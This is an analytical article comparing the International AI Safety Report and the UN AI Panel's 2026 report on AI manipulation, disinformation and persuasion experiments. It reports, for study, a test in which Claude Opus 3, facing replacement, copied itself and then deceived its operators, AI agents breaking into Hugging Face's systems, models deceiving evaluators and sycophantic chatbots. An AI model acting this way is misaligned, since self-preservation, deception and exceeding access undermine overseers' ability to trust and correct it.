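# AI-enabled manipulation and disinformation in international assessments of advanced AI

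## The international reports and the terms they use

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries collect and weigh the existing research on a question and tell governments what it supports. The experts do not run their own experiments or prescribe policy. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2023 governments have commissioned similar work on advanced artificial intelligence, and both of the main reports cover manipulation. The worry is that people or companies can use AI systems to change what others believe or do without them quite noticing, and to produce more false content than anyone could write by hand.

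The two reports are the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report, with the year of the edition) and the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) (the UN Panel report). Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems, such as chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

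### The Safety Report

The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the month of the follow-up summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, the Safety Report 2026, in February 2026, and it is still the latest.

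A team of more than 30 people writes the text and has full discretion over it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an Expert Advisory Panel whose members were nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although American companies build many of the leading models. The panel gives only technical feedback, and governments do not approve the text. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio has final responsibility.

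The industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products Bengio and colleagues assess. Some reviewers also wrote studies that the report discusses, which is normal in a small field. Kobi Hackenburg, who led a persuasion experiment with 76,977 participants that the report relies on heavily, is listed as an informal reader.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in October, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that an annual report was too slow, so they were issuing a shorter "Key Update" nine months after the first full edition. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. Australia's Department of Industry, in *Second key update* (2025), described it, like the main series, as a synthesis of evidence with no specific policy recommendations.

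The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It still includes manipulation but drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright.

### The UN Panel

In September 2024 a group of UN advisers proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with no more than two from any one country. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could conflict with the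 work.

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, and the UN (2026) released its Preliminary Report on 1 July. Four months is very little time to assess topics ranging from agriculture to child safety, so the report really is preliminary. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The Panel's mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It is unclear whether the mandate covers campaigns run by armed forces or intelligence services, but the Panel does discuss influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change the opinions or behaviour of a target population.

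Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The Panel's members answer only to each other, and their findings represent a "broad consensus". Under their disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, and the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). A sentence in the UN Panel report is therefore one that the group as a whole could accept without a vote, though any of the 40 members may disagree with it.

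The two reports are also not entirely independent. Besides Bengio, at least two people worked on both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the Safety Report 2026 and are members of the UN Panel. Agreement between the reports is still evidence, but weaker than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim edition | General-purpose AI, first synthesis |
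| January 2025 | Safety Report 2025 | Capabilities and a wide range of risks |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Safety Report 2026 | "Emerging risks" at the frontier |
| July 2026 | UN Panel report | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
| September 2026 | UN Panel's first thematic brief | AI agents and loss of control |
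| 2027 (due) | UN Panel's first comprehensive report | Opportunities, risks and impacts |

Between annual reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The first, which the UN announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerns an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief is not directly about manipulation, but it set off an argument about the Panel. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the Panel had picked this case first, objected that its members treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle, and criticized the Panel's "structural opacity". A few days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest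 After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. These complaints do not directly address the evidence on manipulation, but they bear on how much weight a reader should give the Panel's choice of emphasis.

### Persuasion, manipulation and disinformation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It includes both a doctor's advice and a swindler's pitch. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion. Manipulation is "influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief.

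Two examples that they reproduce show the distinction most clearly. In the first, Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a phishing email from an AI-written profile of the target. The email praises the recipient's recent paper, proposes a research collaboration, mentions a deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. This is clearly manipulation, because the email works only if the recipient does not understand what the link is for.

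The second comes from an experiment by Costello and colleagues, who instructed GPT-4 to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. One participant held that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. The model answered that steel can give way without melting, because it loses about half its strength at 650 °C. The participant can look that up and reject the argument if the figure is wrong. This is about as close to rational persuasion as a chatbot gets, though Bengio and colleagues still call it only "potentially beneficial". A strict reader could object that the model had been instructed to change minds, and that any participant who did not know this lacked "full awareness".

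Companion apps, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners, are a harder case. They have tens of millions of users. Some developers have tuned them to keep users engaged, and several studies have found that such products can foster psychological dependence. Users choose the app, know that it is software, and may well say that the conversations help. But few can know how much of the replies' warmth comes from that tuning, and someone who wants another hour of conversation tonight might, on reflection, want less. Bengio and colleagues face this conflict between momentary and considered wishes when they discuss remedies, and they do not settle which should count.

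Cases like this are part of why researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. The definition also makes the line hard to draw, because it relies on awareness, understanding and authentic endorsement, which are states of mind that come in degrees. Few people fully understand why a given message moved them, so a strict reading would count most advertisers and many teachers as manipulators, while a loose reading would clear anyone who avoids outright lies. Requiring honesty doesn't resolve the problem either, since someone then has to decide what is true, which Bengio and colleagues call "a thorny concept".

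The way researchers measure persuasion makes it harder to separate from manipulation. Most experimenters in this field ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after seeing AI-generated content. The results show how much people's views changed, but not whether a good argument or a trick changed them. Accordingly, Bengio and colleagues discuss all sorts of persuasion in a section on manipulation, and their table of "model manipulation capabilities" includes the conspiracy experiment, with a note that the persuasion in it was arguably beneficial. Many of the numbers cited as evidence of AI manipulation are strictly evidence of AI persuasion, and showing that the persuasion was manipulative takes a further argument. The same difficulty hampers regulation, because a rule strict enough to stop manipulation would probably also restrict useful tutoring, emotional support and ordinary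 selling.

A second difficulty is identifying whose goal the manipulation serves. In the phishing case it is the criminal's, but in other cases nobody set out to manipulate anyone. For example, developers train chatbots on user feedback and users reward agreement, so the chatbots become sycophantic, meaning they tend to flatter users and agree with them whether or not the users are right. Bengio and colleagues sensibly include such cases as "unintended manipulative effects", but this stretches a definition based on influencing people "in order to achieve a goal".

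The UN Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this wording leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio approves of a bullet point elsewhere in the document, in which the Panel traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, such as targeting and amplification, rather than to individual outputs. Omitting people from the definition matters more for manipulation than for, say, factual errors, because manipulation involves a goal that somebody must hold.

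Misinformation and disinformation are false or misleading content, whereas manipulation is a way one party influences another. Disinformation is content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, while misinformation need not involve that intent. A campaign team that publishes a fabricated recording of an opponent spreads disinformation, and a voter who believes the recording and passes it on spreads misinformation. When a chatbot invents a statistic in answer to an honest question, "misinformation" is the safer word, since nobody meant to deceive. If an operator has instructed the chatbot to invent statistics, the invented statistics are disinformation.

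The categories only partly overlap. Someone can manipulate a person using only true statements, by choosing which ones to mention or by exploiting loneliness, so even good fact-checking cannot catch all manipulation. People can also spread falsehoods in good faith.

Much of the vocabulary in the UN Panel report concerns whole societies rather than individual listeners. Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The liar's dividend is the benefit wrongdoers gain when the existence of deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of real people doing or saying things they did not) makes genuine evidence easier to deny. Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content produced at scale to simulate public agreement that does not exist. A before-and-after test of one person's opinion would not detect any of these harms. Where the two reports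 draw different lessons about AI and public life, the difference may arise because they cover different things.

### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe what they call the evidence dilemma, in which AI systems change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. The UN Panel report puts more emphasis on the risk of waiting, because the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late for them to act on it. Secretary-General António Guterres emphasized this risk even more strongly when the UN released the report, warning that "the cost of waiting is rising". The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, methods for inspecting what goes on inside models, and monitoring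 after release.

AI capabilities are improving quickly. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at about 25%. The UN Panel report gives a figure of 88% for 2026. Persuasion research also goes out of date quickly, because a careful experiment takes months to run and longer to publish. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models in the two examples above, already had successors on the market when the Safety Report 2026 came out.

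Besides the problem of speed, evidence of manipulation is hard to collect. People cannot report that someone has shifted their opinions if they are unaware of it, whereas people who lose money to a scam eventually find out. Experiments cannot easily fill the gap, because manipulating people under realistic conditions raises ethical problems. The companies that run chatbots hold the best records of what the chatbots tell people in ordinary use, and according to the UN Panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Waiting may therefore not produce good evidence unless somebody arranges to collect it.

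The record of early action is not encouraging. Labelling content as AI-generated is cheap, popular and easy to mandate, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that it has not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

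## Where each report places manipulation among other harms

The Safety Report and the UN Panel report draw on overlapping research about manipulation but sort it differently. The Safety Report groups risks by whether the harm comes from someone misusing an AI system, the system malfunctioning, or society changing because so many people use it. The UN Panel report mostly groups them by what is harmed, such as human rights, democracy or children. A fake recording of a politician can therefore come under "malicious use" in the Safety Report and "democracy" in the UN Panel report, even if everyone agrees on the facts. The grouping affects which evidence the writers look for and how much of it they want before expressing concern.

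### Section titles from 2024 to 2026

All three editions of the Safety Report use the same three categories and place manipulation under malicious use, which covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. The second category, malfunctions, covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. The third, systemic risks, covers risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy, which can arise without malicious intent or a malfunction.

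| Category | Interim edition, May 2024 | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; **Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion**; Cyber offence; Dual use science risks | Harm to individuals through fake content; **Manipulation of public opinion**; Cyber offence; Biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; **Influence and manipulation**; Cyberattacks; Biological and chemical risks |
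| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues; Bias and underrepresentation; Loss of control | Reliability issues; Bias; Loss of control | Reliability challenges; Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; Global AI divide; Market concentration and single points of failure; Environment; Privacy; Copyright | Labour market; Global AI R&D divide; Market concentration and single points of failure; Environment; Privacy; Copyright | Labour market impacts; Risks to human autonomy |

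The heading for manipulation is longest in the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cut "disinformation" from it, and a year later Bengio and colleagues cut "public opinion" as well. The first cut removed a limit on the kind of content, and the second removed a limit on the target. The original heading suggests false material aimed at a whole population, while the current one is broad enough to cover a chatbot that tells one person only true things in a way that bypasses their judgement.

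Although the title changed, most of the 2025 section is still about fake content, which Bengio defines as AI output that maliciously or deceptively misrepresents people or events.

The 2025 edition's key findings include two lists of harms, and manipulation of public opinion is in neither. Bengio first lists harms that are "already well established", including scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy violations, and then additional risks for which evidence is "gradually emerging", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Both lists only give examples, so the omission doesn't show that manipulation was judged to fit neither category. It is consistent, though, with the edition's section on manipulation, where Bengio finds "no scientific consensus on the expected impact" of such misuse.

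Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a senior adviser to the interim edition, was less reserved. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Schaake welcomed that edition in 2024 and called on leaders to "mitigate present day harms such as bias, disinformation, and national security risks". Schaake distinguished these from the "future consequences" of more powerful systems, and so treated disinformation as an established harm.

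### What changed in 2026

The narrowing to "emerging risks" removed the four topics that Bengio and colleagues name in their footnote on scope, as well as the sections on the global AI divide and market concentration. The number of systemic risks fell from six to two, and one of the two, human autonomy, is new.

The Safety Report limited its scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The governments at Bletchley Park had distinguished risks at the frontier of AI, such as misuse and loss of control, from broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The Safety Report covered the first group and explicitly left the second to other assessments, naming the UN Panel. This planned division of labour partly explains why the UN Panel writes about democracy and human rights where the Safety Report has a section on misuse, so the difference is not entirely a scientific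 dispute.

However, manipulation doesn't fit neatly in a report about frontier AI, because the most capable models may not be the most persuasive. The UN Panel cites research in which small open-source models, after fine-tuning, were as persuasive as frontier models. If that finding holds up, much of the danger comes from cheap systems that almost anyone can run, and a focus on the leading models will miss some of it.

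The second change in 2026 was a shift in focus from false content broadcast to the public to what Bengio and colleagues call "more subtle forms of manipulation such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation". They attribute the shift to growth in use. ChatGPT went from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in a year, and companion apps also spread. Fake articles can sway voters only if people read them, but a chatbot already has its user's attention, often every day.

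This was a change of emphasis. The 2025 edition had already described research on how AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little oversight) might create and exploit emotional dependence, feed a user's anxieties, or threaten to expose their secrets, but only in one sentence of a section otherwise about public opinion. The 2026 edition still covers political campaigns, but now in the same section as sales agents, companion apps and AI-written complaint letters.

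Three neighbouring sections cover related harms. The first, on AI-generated content and criminal activity, covers fraud, blackmail, defamation and sexual deepfakes. It replaces the earlier section on "harm to individuals". The 2025 report divided harms by the size of the target, with fake content that hurt particular people in one section and campaigns aimed at society in the next. The 2026 report divides them by how the harm works, with the criminal section covering harm from fake content "other than by manipulation". This division is harder to apply because most fraud is a form of manipulation.

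The section on human autonomy is about people's capacity to set and act on goals that reflect their own values. Bengio and colleagues say that autonomy requires authenticity, meaning that a person's values and motives are their own "rather than the result of manipulation or deception". By this definition every successful manipulation damages autonomy, so the section can't be fully separated from the one on manipulation. In practice it covers ordinary use, in which people stop checking a machine's answers, lose skills they no longer practise, or become attached to an AI companion. It also covers the declining quality of the information people encounter, which the 2025 report included in its concerns about public opinion.

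In the section on loss of control, the person at risk of manipulation is the one supervising the AI. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion, deception and "theory of mind" (the ability to infer what people believe and want) among the capabilities that could help a system escape human control. Persuasion here means the ability to convince others to do or believe things, and deception means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. These definitions refer only to outputs and their effects, so they leave open whether the system has any inner experience.

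Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The clearest example is the section on manipulation, which falls under malicious use. That category requires a deliberate wrongdoer, yet the section includes manipulation that nobody intended.

### The UN Panel's arrangement

The UN Panel report discusses manipulation in at least six places, though it has no section called "manipulation". The most important discussions are in a section headed "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality" and a chapter on human rights, information and democracy.

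In its section on shared reality, the UN Panel first argues that AI makes it harder to tell authentic material from generated material, which lets wrongdoers deny real evidence and simulate public support. It then turns to a second, "structural challenge", which is persuasion in millions of private conversations between people and chatbots. The two problems have different remedies, because labels and watermarks might help with a forged video but do nothing for a user who already knows that the advice comes from a machine.

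The UN Panel's chapter on democracy describes a "persuasion and manipulation architecture" that AI has made possible on a large scale. It consists of synthetic social proof, in which AI makes something look more popular than it is, and systems that adapt to each person in real time. "Architecture" is a strong word for a collection of separate products and techniques, mostly run by people with no common plan, but it suits the Panel's view that design and deployment matter more than single messages.

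The UN Panel also uses a broader definition of AI here. Bengio and colleagues keep to general-purpose AI and say that the role of social media platforms and other systems that distribute content needs more research. The Panel counts the ranking algorithms that decide what people see among the systems of persuasion, because those that platforms optimise for engagement amplify polarising and emotional material. These algorithms were in use long before chatbots, so some of the harm that the Panel attributes to "AI" is older than the technology that most of its report is about. This alone would make its assessment more pessimistic.

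The same chapter includes a kind of influence that barely fits the Safety Report's categories. In a study of 37 countries, large language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. The UN Panel suggests that state media might shape the models' outputs through their training data. This influence may be unintended, since a government can control its press for domestic reasons and affect foreign chatbots by accident. In the 2025 Safety Report, the finding would have fit best in the section on bias, which the 2026 edition no longer has. The closest match in the 2026 edition is the discussion of biased information in the section on autonomy. However, the finding is a correlation between countries and doesn't show that anyone changed their mind after talking to a slanted model.

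Influence operations also appear in the section on AI agents, as the sixth of nine items, between attacks on agents and faster science. The UN Panel warns that groups of agents could run operations continuously and without human direction by coordinating with each other, infiltrating communities and fabricating consensus. The Panel describes this as something such systems "can enable" and cites no real campaign for it at that point.

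### Four cases

The Safety Report 2026 places voice-cloning scams under criminal activity. It describes executives who transferred millions to impostors and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to a supposed relative, and it cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Such scams, like phishing emails, also fit the report's own definition of manipulation, and its manipulation section mentions these tricks again. The UN Panel's report has no section on fraud. It lists fraud among possible malicious uses, and elsewhere notes that safeguards designed for other countries may not fit East Africa, where a scam might run through mobile money platforms in local languages.

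The Safety Report's manipulation section was originally about campaigns in which a network of bots poses as ordinary voters and praises a candidate. Such a campaign would come under that section in every edition. In the UN Panel report, its place depends on which feature is being considered. The campaign belongs with the risks of agents if agents run it, while the false appearance of support belongs under shared reality and the effect on voters' rights under democracy.

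In 2025, companion chatbots that foster dependence had no obvious place among the harms. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues treat them as unintended manipulation and also discuss them in a separate box in the section on autonomy. The UN Panel discusses companions in its chapter on individual flourishing and child safety. More surprisingly, it puts a box on deaths linked to flattering chatbots in the section on shared reality, next to disinformation. The Panel seems to reason that a chatbot that confirms whatever a user believes can cause that person to lose touch with reality, much as widespread falsehoods can cause a society to. The analogy is suggestive, but the two harms require quite different evidence.

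The last case is an AI system that misleads its operators. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators would replace it. When "management" asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, it reasoned that it should "be vague and redirect their attention", then replied that it could not copy itself. Bengio and colleagues print this exchange as an example of persuasive content in the manipulation section, under malicious use, and also discuss the experiment under loss of control, which is a malfunction. The second placement makes more sense because no malicious user was involved.

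The UN Panel treats deception by AI systems primarily as a measurement problem. A system that can mislead people about its knowledge, plans or capabilities can also spoil the tests meant to show whether it is safe. The Panel calls such deception "increasingly observed in practice", which is a stronger claim than Bengio and colleagues made five months earlier, when they described "relatively simple examples" from laboratories.

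### Manipulation beside cyberattacks and biological weapons

Each report's summary is the quickest guide to how seriously it treats each risk. The phrases below come from the summaries, except the UN Panel's phrase on biological weapons, which comes from its list of evidence gaps.

| Document | Manipulation | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2025 | Evidence of how common and effective it is "remains limited" | State-sponsored actors "are actively exploring AI to survey target systems" | In tests of weapons planning, an AI system "sometimes performed better than human experts" |
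| Safety Report 2026 | "documented but not yet widespread" | Criminals and state-associated attackers "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations" | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that models would assist novices |
| UN Panel report | "contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity" | Criminals "documented using AI systems to assist in cyberattacks" | The actual extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |

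The Safety Report's wording on cyberattacks became firmer between 2025 and 2026, going from "exploring" to "using", while its wording on manipulation barely changed. In the manipulation section, Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of AI's ability to produce manipulative content has increased. But their list of key developments since the previous edition includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, not manipulation.

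A table in the 2026 edition's section on cyberattacks complicates this ranking. In it, Bengio and colleagues assess how far AI contributed to four kinds of threat between 2024 and 2025. They judge it "very likely" that AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" that it contributed to the continued high level of influence operations. They call its contribution to the theft of data and credentials limited and probably secondary to other factors. They are thus more confident that AI plays a real part in influence operations than in some of the hacking that their summary treats as the better-established danger.

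These judgements are compatible because the table covers only whether AI helped to produce an activity, not whether the activity succeeded. An operator who posts 10,000 AI-written comments may have persuaded nobody, whereas a hacker who breaks into a network has done damage that the victim can inspect.

Cyber capability is also much easier to measure than manipulation. The UN Panel reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports that work with advanced models raised the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from roughly 20–30 a month to 423 in April 2026. Anyone with the code can check that a flaw is real. There is no comparable evidence for manipulation, since even a large experiment yields only an average change in the opinions people report.

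For biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues cite no attack that AI made possible, and they say that obtaining materials and carrying out difficult procedures may still stop most novices. Several companies nevertheless added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule the danger out. For manipulation, by contrast, the summary focuses on how common it already is in the real world. If they asked instead whether anyone can rule out serious harm, as the companies did for biological weapons, the laboratory results on persuasion would probably be enough to justify precautions.

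There are decent reasons for the double standard. An engineered pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people before anyone understood what had happened, while a society can sometimes notice that it has been misled and correct itself. Precautions against manipulation also inconvenience more people, because persuasion is part of ordinary conversation, while refusing detailed questions about dangerous pathogens affects a small group of researchers. Still, Bengio and colleagues don't explain this reasoning, and a reader who compares only the summary phrases could conclude that the evidence for biological harm is stronger than the evidence for manipulation, when the evidence of harm that has already occurred is stronger for manipulation.

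In its summary, the UN Panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" if risk management falls behind. It lists disinformation alongside biotechnology and cybersecurity as possible misuses, but doesn't rank the three. Its strongest language is about public life. It describes epistemic erosion (people's declining ability to tell truth from falsehood), along with concentrated power and a fragmented shared reality, as "foundational threats to democratic society".

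### A misuse risk or a harm to democracy

The case for treating manipulation as misuse, and judging it by its demonstrated effects, is that claims about it become testable. Bengio sets out the stages between someone's intention to manipulate the public and any effect on society. The manipulator has to produce the content and get it in front of people, who then have to believe it and act on it. Evidence is strong for the first stage and sparse for the later ones, although Bengio cautions that this reflects missing research and doesn't prove that campaigns fail. A writer who keeps to these stages will notice that "AI writes convincing lies" doesn't establish that "AI is destroying democracy".

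Past experience supports some caution about claims of harm. Bengio cites a review of 99 empirical studies of fake news, only eight of which tried to measure its direct effects. Those eight generally found that few people consumed fake news and that consumption was concentrated in particular groups, which cast doubt on earlier claims about elections. Overreaction can also do harm, since measures against manipulation can restrict free speech. People may adapt to manipulation, as they did to photo editing software.

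This approach works best when there is a culprit and a measurable change of mind. It is of little use for assessing harm to a public that believes nothing in particular but has stopped trusting anything. Bengio and colleagues also note that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because its victims aren't in control of their own behaviour. If those ethicists are right, counting the votes a campaign changed leaves out part of the harm.

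The UN Panel's framing deals with that objection better because it connects election deepfakes with articles 17, 18, 19 and 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which concern privacy, freedom of thought, freedom of opinion and expression, and participation in public affairs. A voter who gets a call in a politician's cloned voice telling them to stay at home has a complaint whether or not they vote.

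The UN Panel's framing also connects harms that the Safety Report separates. The Safety Report 2026 treats a sexual deepfake of a journalist as a crime against her. The UN Panel adds that such attacks can deter women from taking part in public life, which would also make them attacks on democracy. Bengio mentioned this effect in 2025 but found the evidence largely anecdotal.

But the structural case depends on effects on individuals leading to effects on whole societies, which nobody has established. The UN Panel admits in its list of evidence gaps that this pathway "remains poorly understood". Bengio and colleagues call the idea that damage to individual autonomy could build up into wider social harm "highly speculative". The Panel leaves that uncertainty out of its headline claims. In one place it writes of "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes".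 It makes a safer claim elsewhere, that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while "others contest that characterization".

Critics have also attacked the UN Panel for hiding the people responsible. Salvaggio's objection to its definition of AI also applies to the sentence about a manipulation architecture, in which "AI" is the subject. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson weren't writing about manipulation, but their complaint about treating corporate failures as technical ones would also count against calling a flattering chatbot a malfunction, because a companion that a company tunes to keep people talking is working as designed when they can't stop.

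I think each framing suits a different part of the subject. The Safety Report's standard of demonstrated effects works better for covert campaigns, because these have operators to identify and audiences to measure.

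## Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders

Most of the demonstrated effects of AI on people's opinions come from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who meets a persuasive AI and who doesn't. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes research at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and lists four cheaper methods. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to manipulate someone, have it try to influence a simulated user, ask experts to attack it, or read logs of real conversations. Automated tests are the most common because developers can run them regularly. Gausen's team prefers trials with real people, because whether an argument works depends on who reads it and what they already believed, and simulated users are a poor guide to how real people will respond.

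### How the experiments work

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant to a group at random. One group will meet the AI and another may meet human persuaders. The control group gets something that shouldn't affect their opinion, such as a chat about recycling.
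3. Each participant reads a text or has a conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. The researchers take each group's average change and subtract the control group's average change. The result is the persuasive effect.

Suppose all three groups start with an average rating of 45. Afterwards, the AI group averages 60, the group that talked with human persuaders averages 55, and the control group averages 47. The control group moved by 2 points although nobody tried to persuade it, perhaps because people thought harder about the question the second time. The AI's effect is therefore (60 − 45) − (47 − 45) = 13 percentage points (pp). The humans' effect is 8 pp, which is 5 pp less than the AI's. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so with enough participants the conversation is the only plausible cause of the difference.

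Those ratings are made up, but the effects are close to those that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with champion debaters. They calculated the effects with a regression that predicts each person's second rating from the first rating, the issue, the number of conversations the person has already had and the group. The regression also allows for differences between individual persuaders and participants.

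An average effect of 13 percentage points might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. Percentage points may refer to a rating or, in an experiment on petitions, to the difference in the share of people who sign. The measured effect also depends on the control, since an AI will look more persuasive when compared with an irrelevant chat than with a good leaflet.

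### The experiments in the Safety Report 2026

Bengio and colleagues list seven experiments that they consider representative. One of them, with 76,977 participants, mainly concerned what makes an AI more persuasive. These are the other six:

| Subject | Participants | What participants met | AI effect | Human effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda | 8,221 | Text | +21.2 pp | +23 pp |
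| Policy issues | 25,982 | Text | +9 pp | +8 pp |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | Conversation | +17 pp | +9 pp |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 2,190 | Conversation (3 turns) | −16.5 pp | Not tested |
| Opinions on social media | 1,506 | AI writing suggestions (5 minutes) | +13 pp | Not tested |
| Errors at work | 108 | AI assistance (30 minutes) | +40 pp in error rate | Not tested |

Only three of the six experiments had a human baseline, the result that people achieve on the same task. The most realistic baseline is in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), in which Goldstein and colleagues used propaganda from real covert campaigns. The AI's text was almost as persuasive. That is probably good enough for someone running such a campaign, since a model is much cheaper than a staff of writers. The result doesn't show that the original campaigns worked, because the researchers supplied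 the readers, whereas a real campaign has to reach its own. In the experiment on policy issues, which Kobi Hackenburg also led, the human and AI messages were about equally persuasive.

The AI did much better in the trivia experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, where it could hold a conversation. It moved people's beliefs about the right answer almost twice as far as human persuaders did, even though the humans could earn bonuses. But the questions were simple and few people have strong feelings about trivia, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to political persuasion.

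Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that mattered to the participants, and the drop in belief was still there two months later. They didn't test human persuaders, so a well-informed and patient friend might have done just as well. In a 2026 paper, Costello and other colleagues found that models could also talk people into conspiracy theories.

The experiment with writing suggestions comes closest to manipulation in the Safety Report's sense. Participants wrote about social media with an AI that suggested text slanted towards one view, and their opinions shifted by 13 percentage points. Fewer than 30% noticed the slant. Nobody tried to argue with them, so they had no obvious reason to be on guard.

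The experiment on errors at work has the largest effect and by far the smallest sample. Participants worked through realistic scenarios with 40,000-word documents and had $30 at stake, and an AI that was trying to cause errors raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. If the researchers split the 108 participants into two equal groups, the margin of error would be up to 19 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from about 20 to 60 points, which is still large. Documents of that length are hard to check in half an hour, so this is probably a better test of misplaced trust than of persuasion.

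*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a more modest result from a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, in which AI was, on average, about as persuasive as humans. Results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. This fits the table, where AI roughly tied with humans in writing and beat them in conversation.

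In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was at least as persuasive as non-experts, and that it matched experts at writing persuasive static text. They had no experiment in which AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in conversation.

### AI against champion debaters

That experiment appeared four months later. It is now the main result in the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years' work, dated 7 December. The review covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. (Gausen gave a total of nearly 100,000 a year earlier, so the two counts presumably include different studies.)

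Hackenburg and colleagues recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the political part of the study, each participant rated one of ten positions on UK policy. A website then paired them with a persuader for a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. The control group discussed a neutral topic with ChatGPT-4o.

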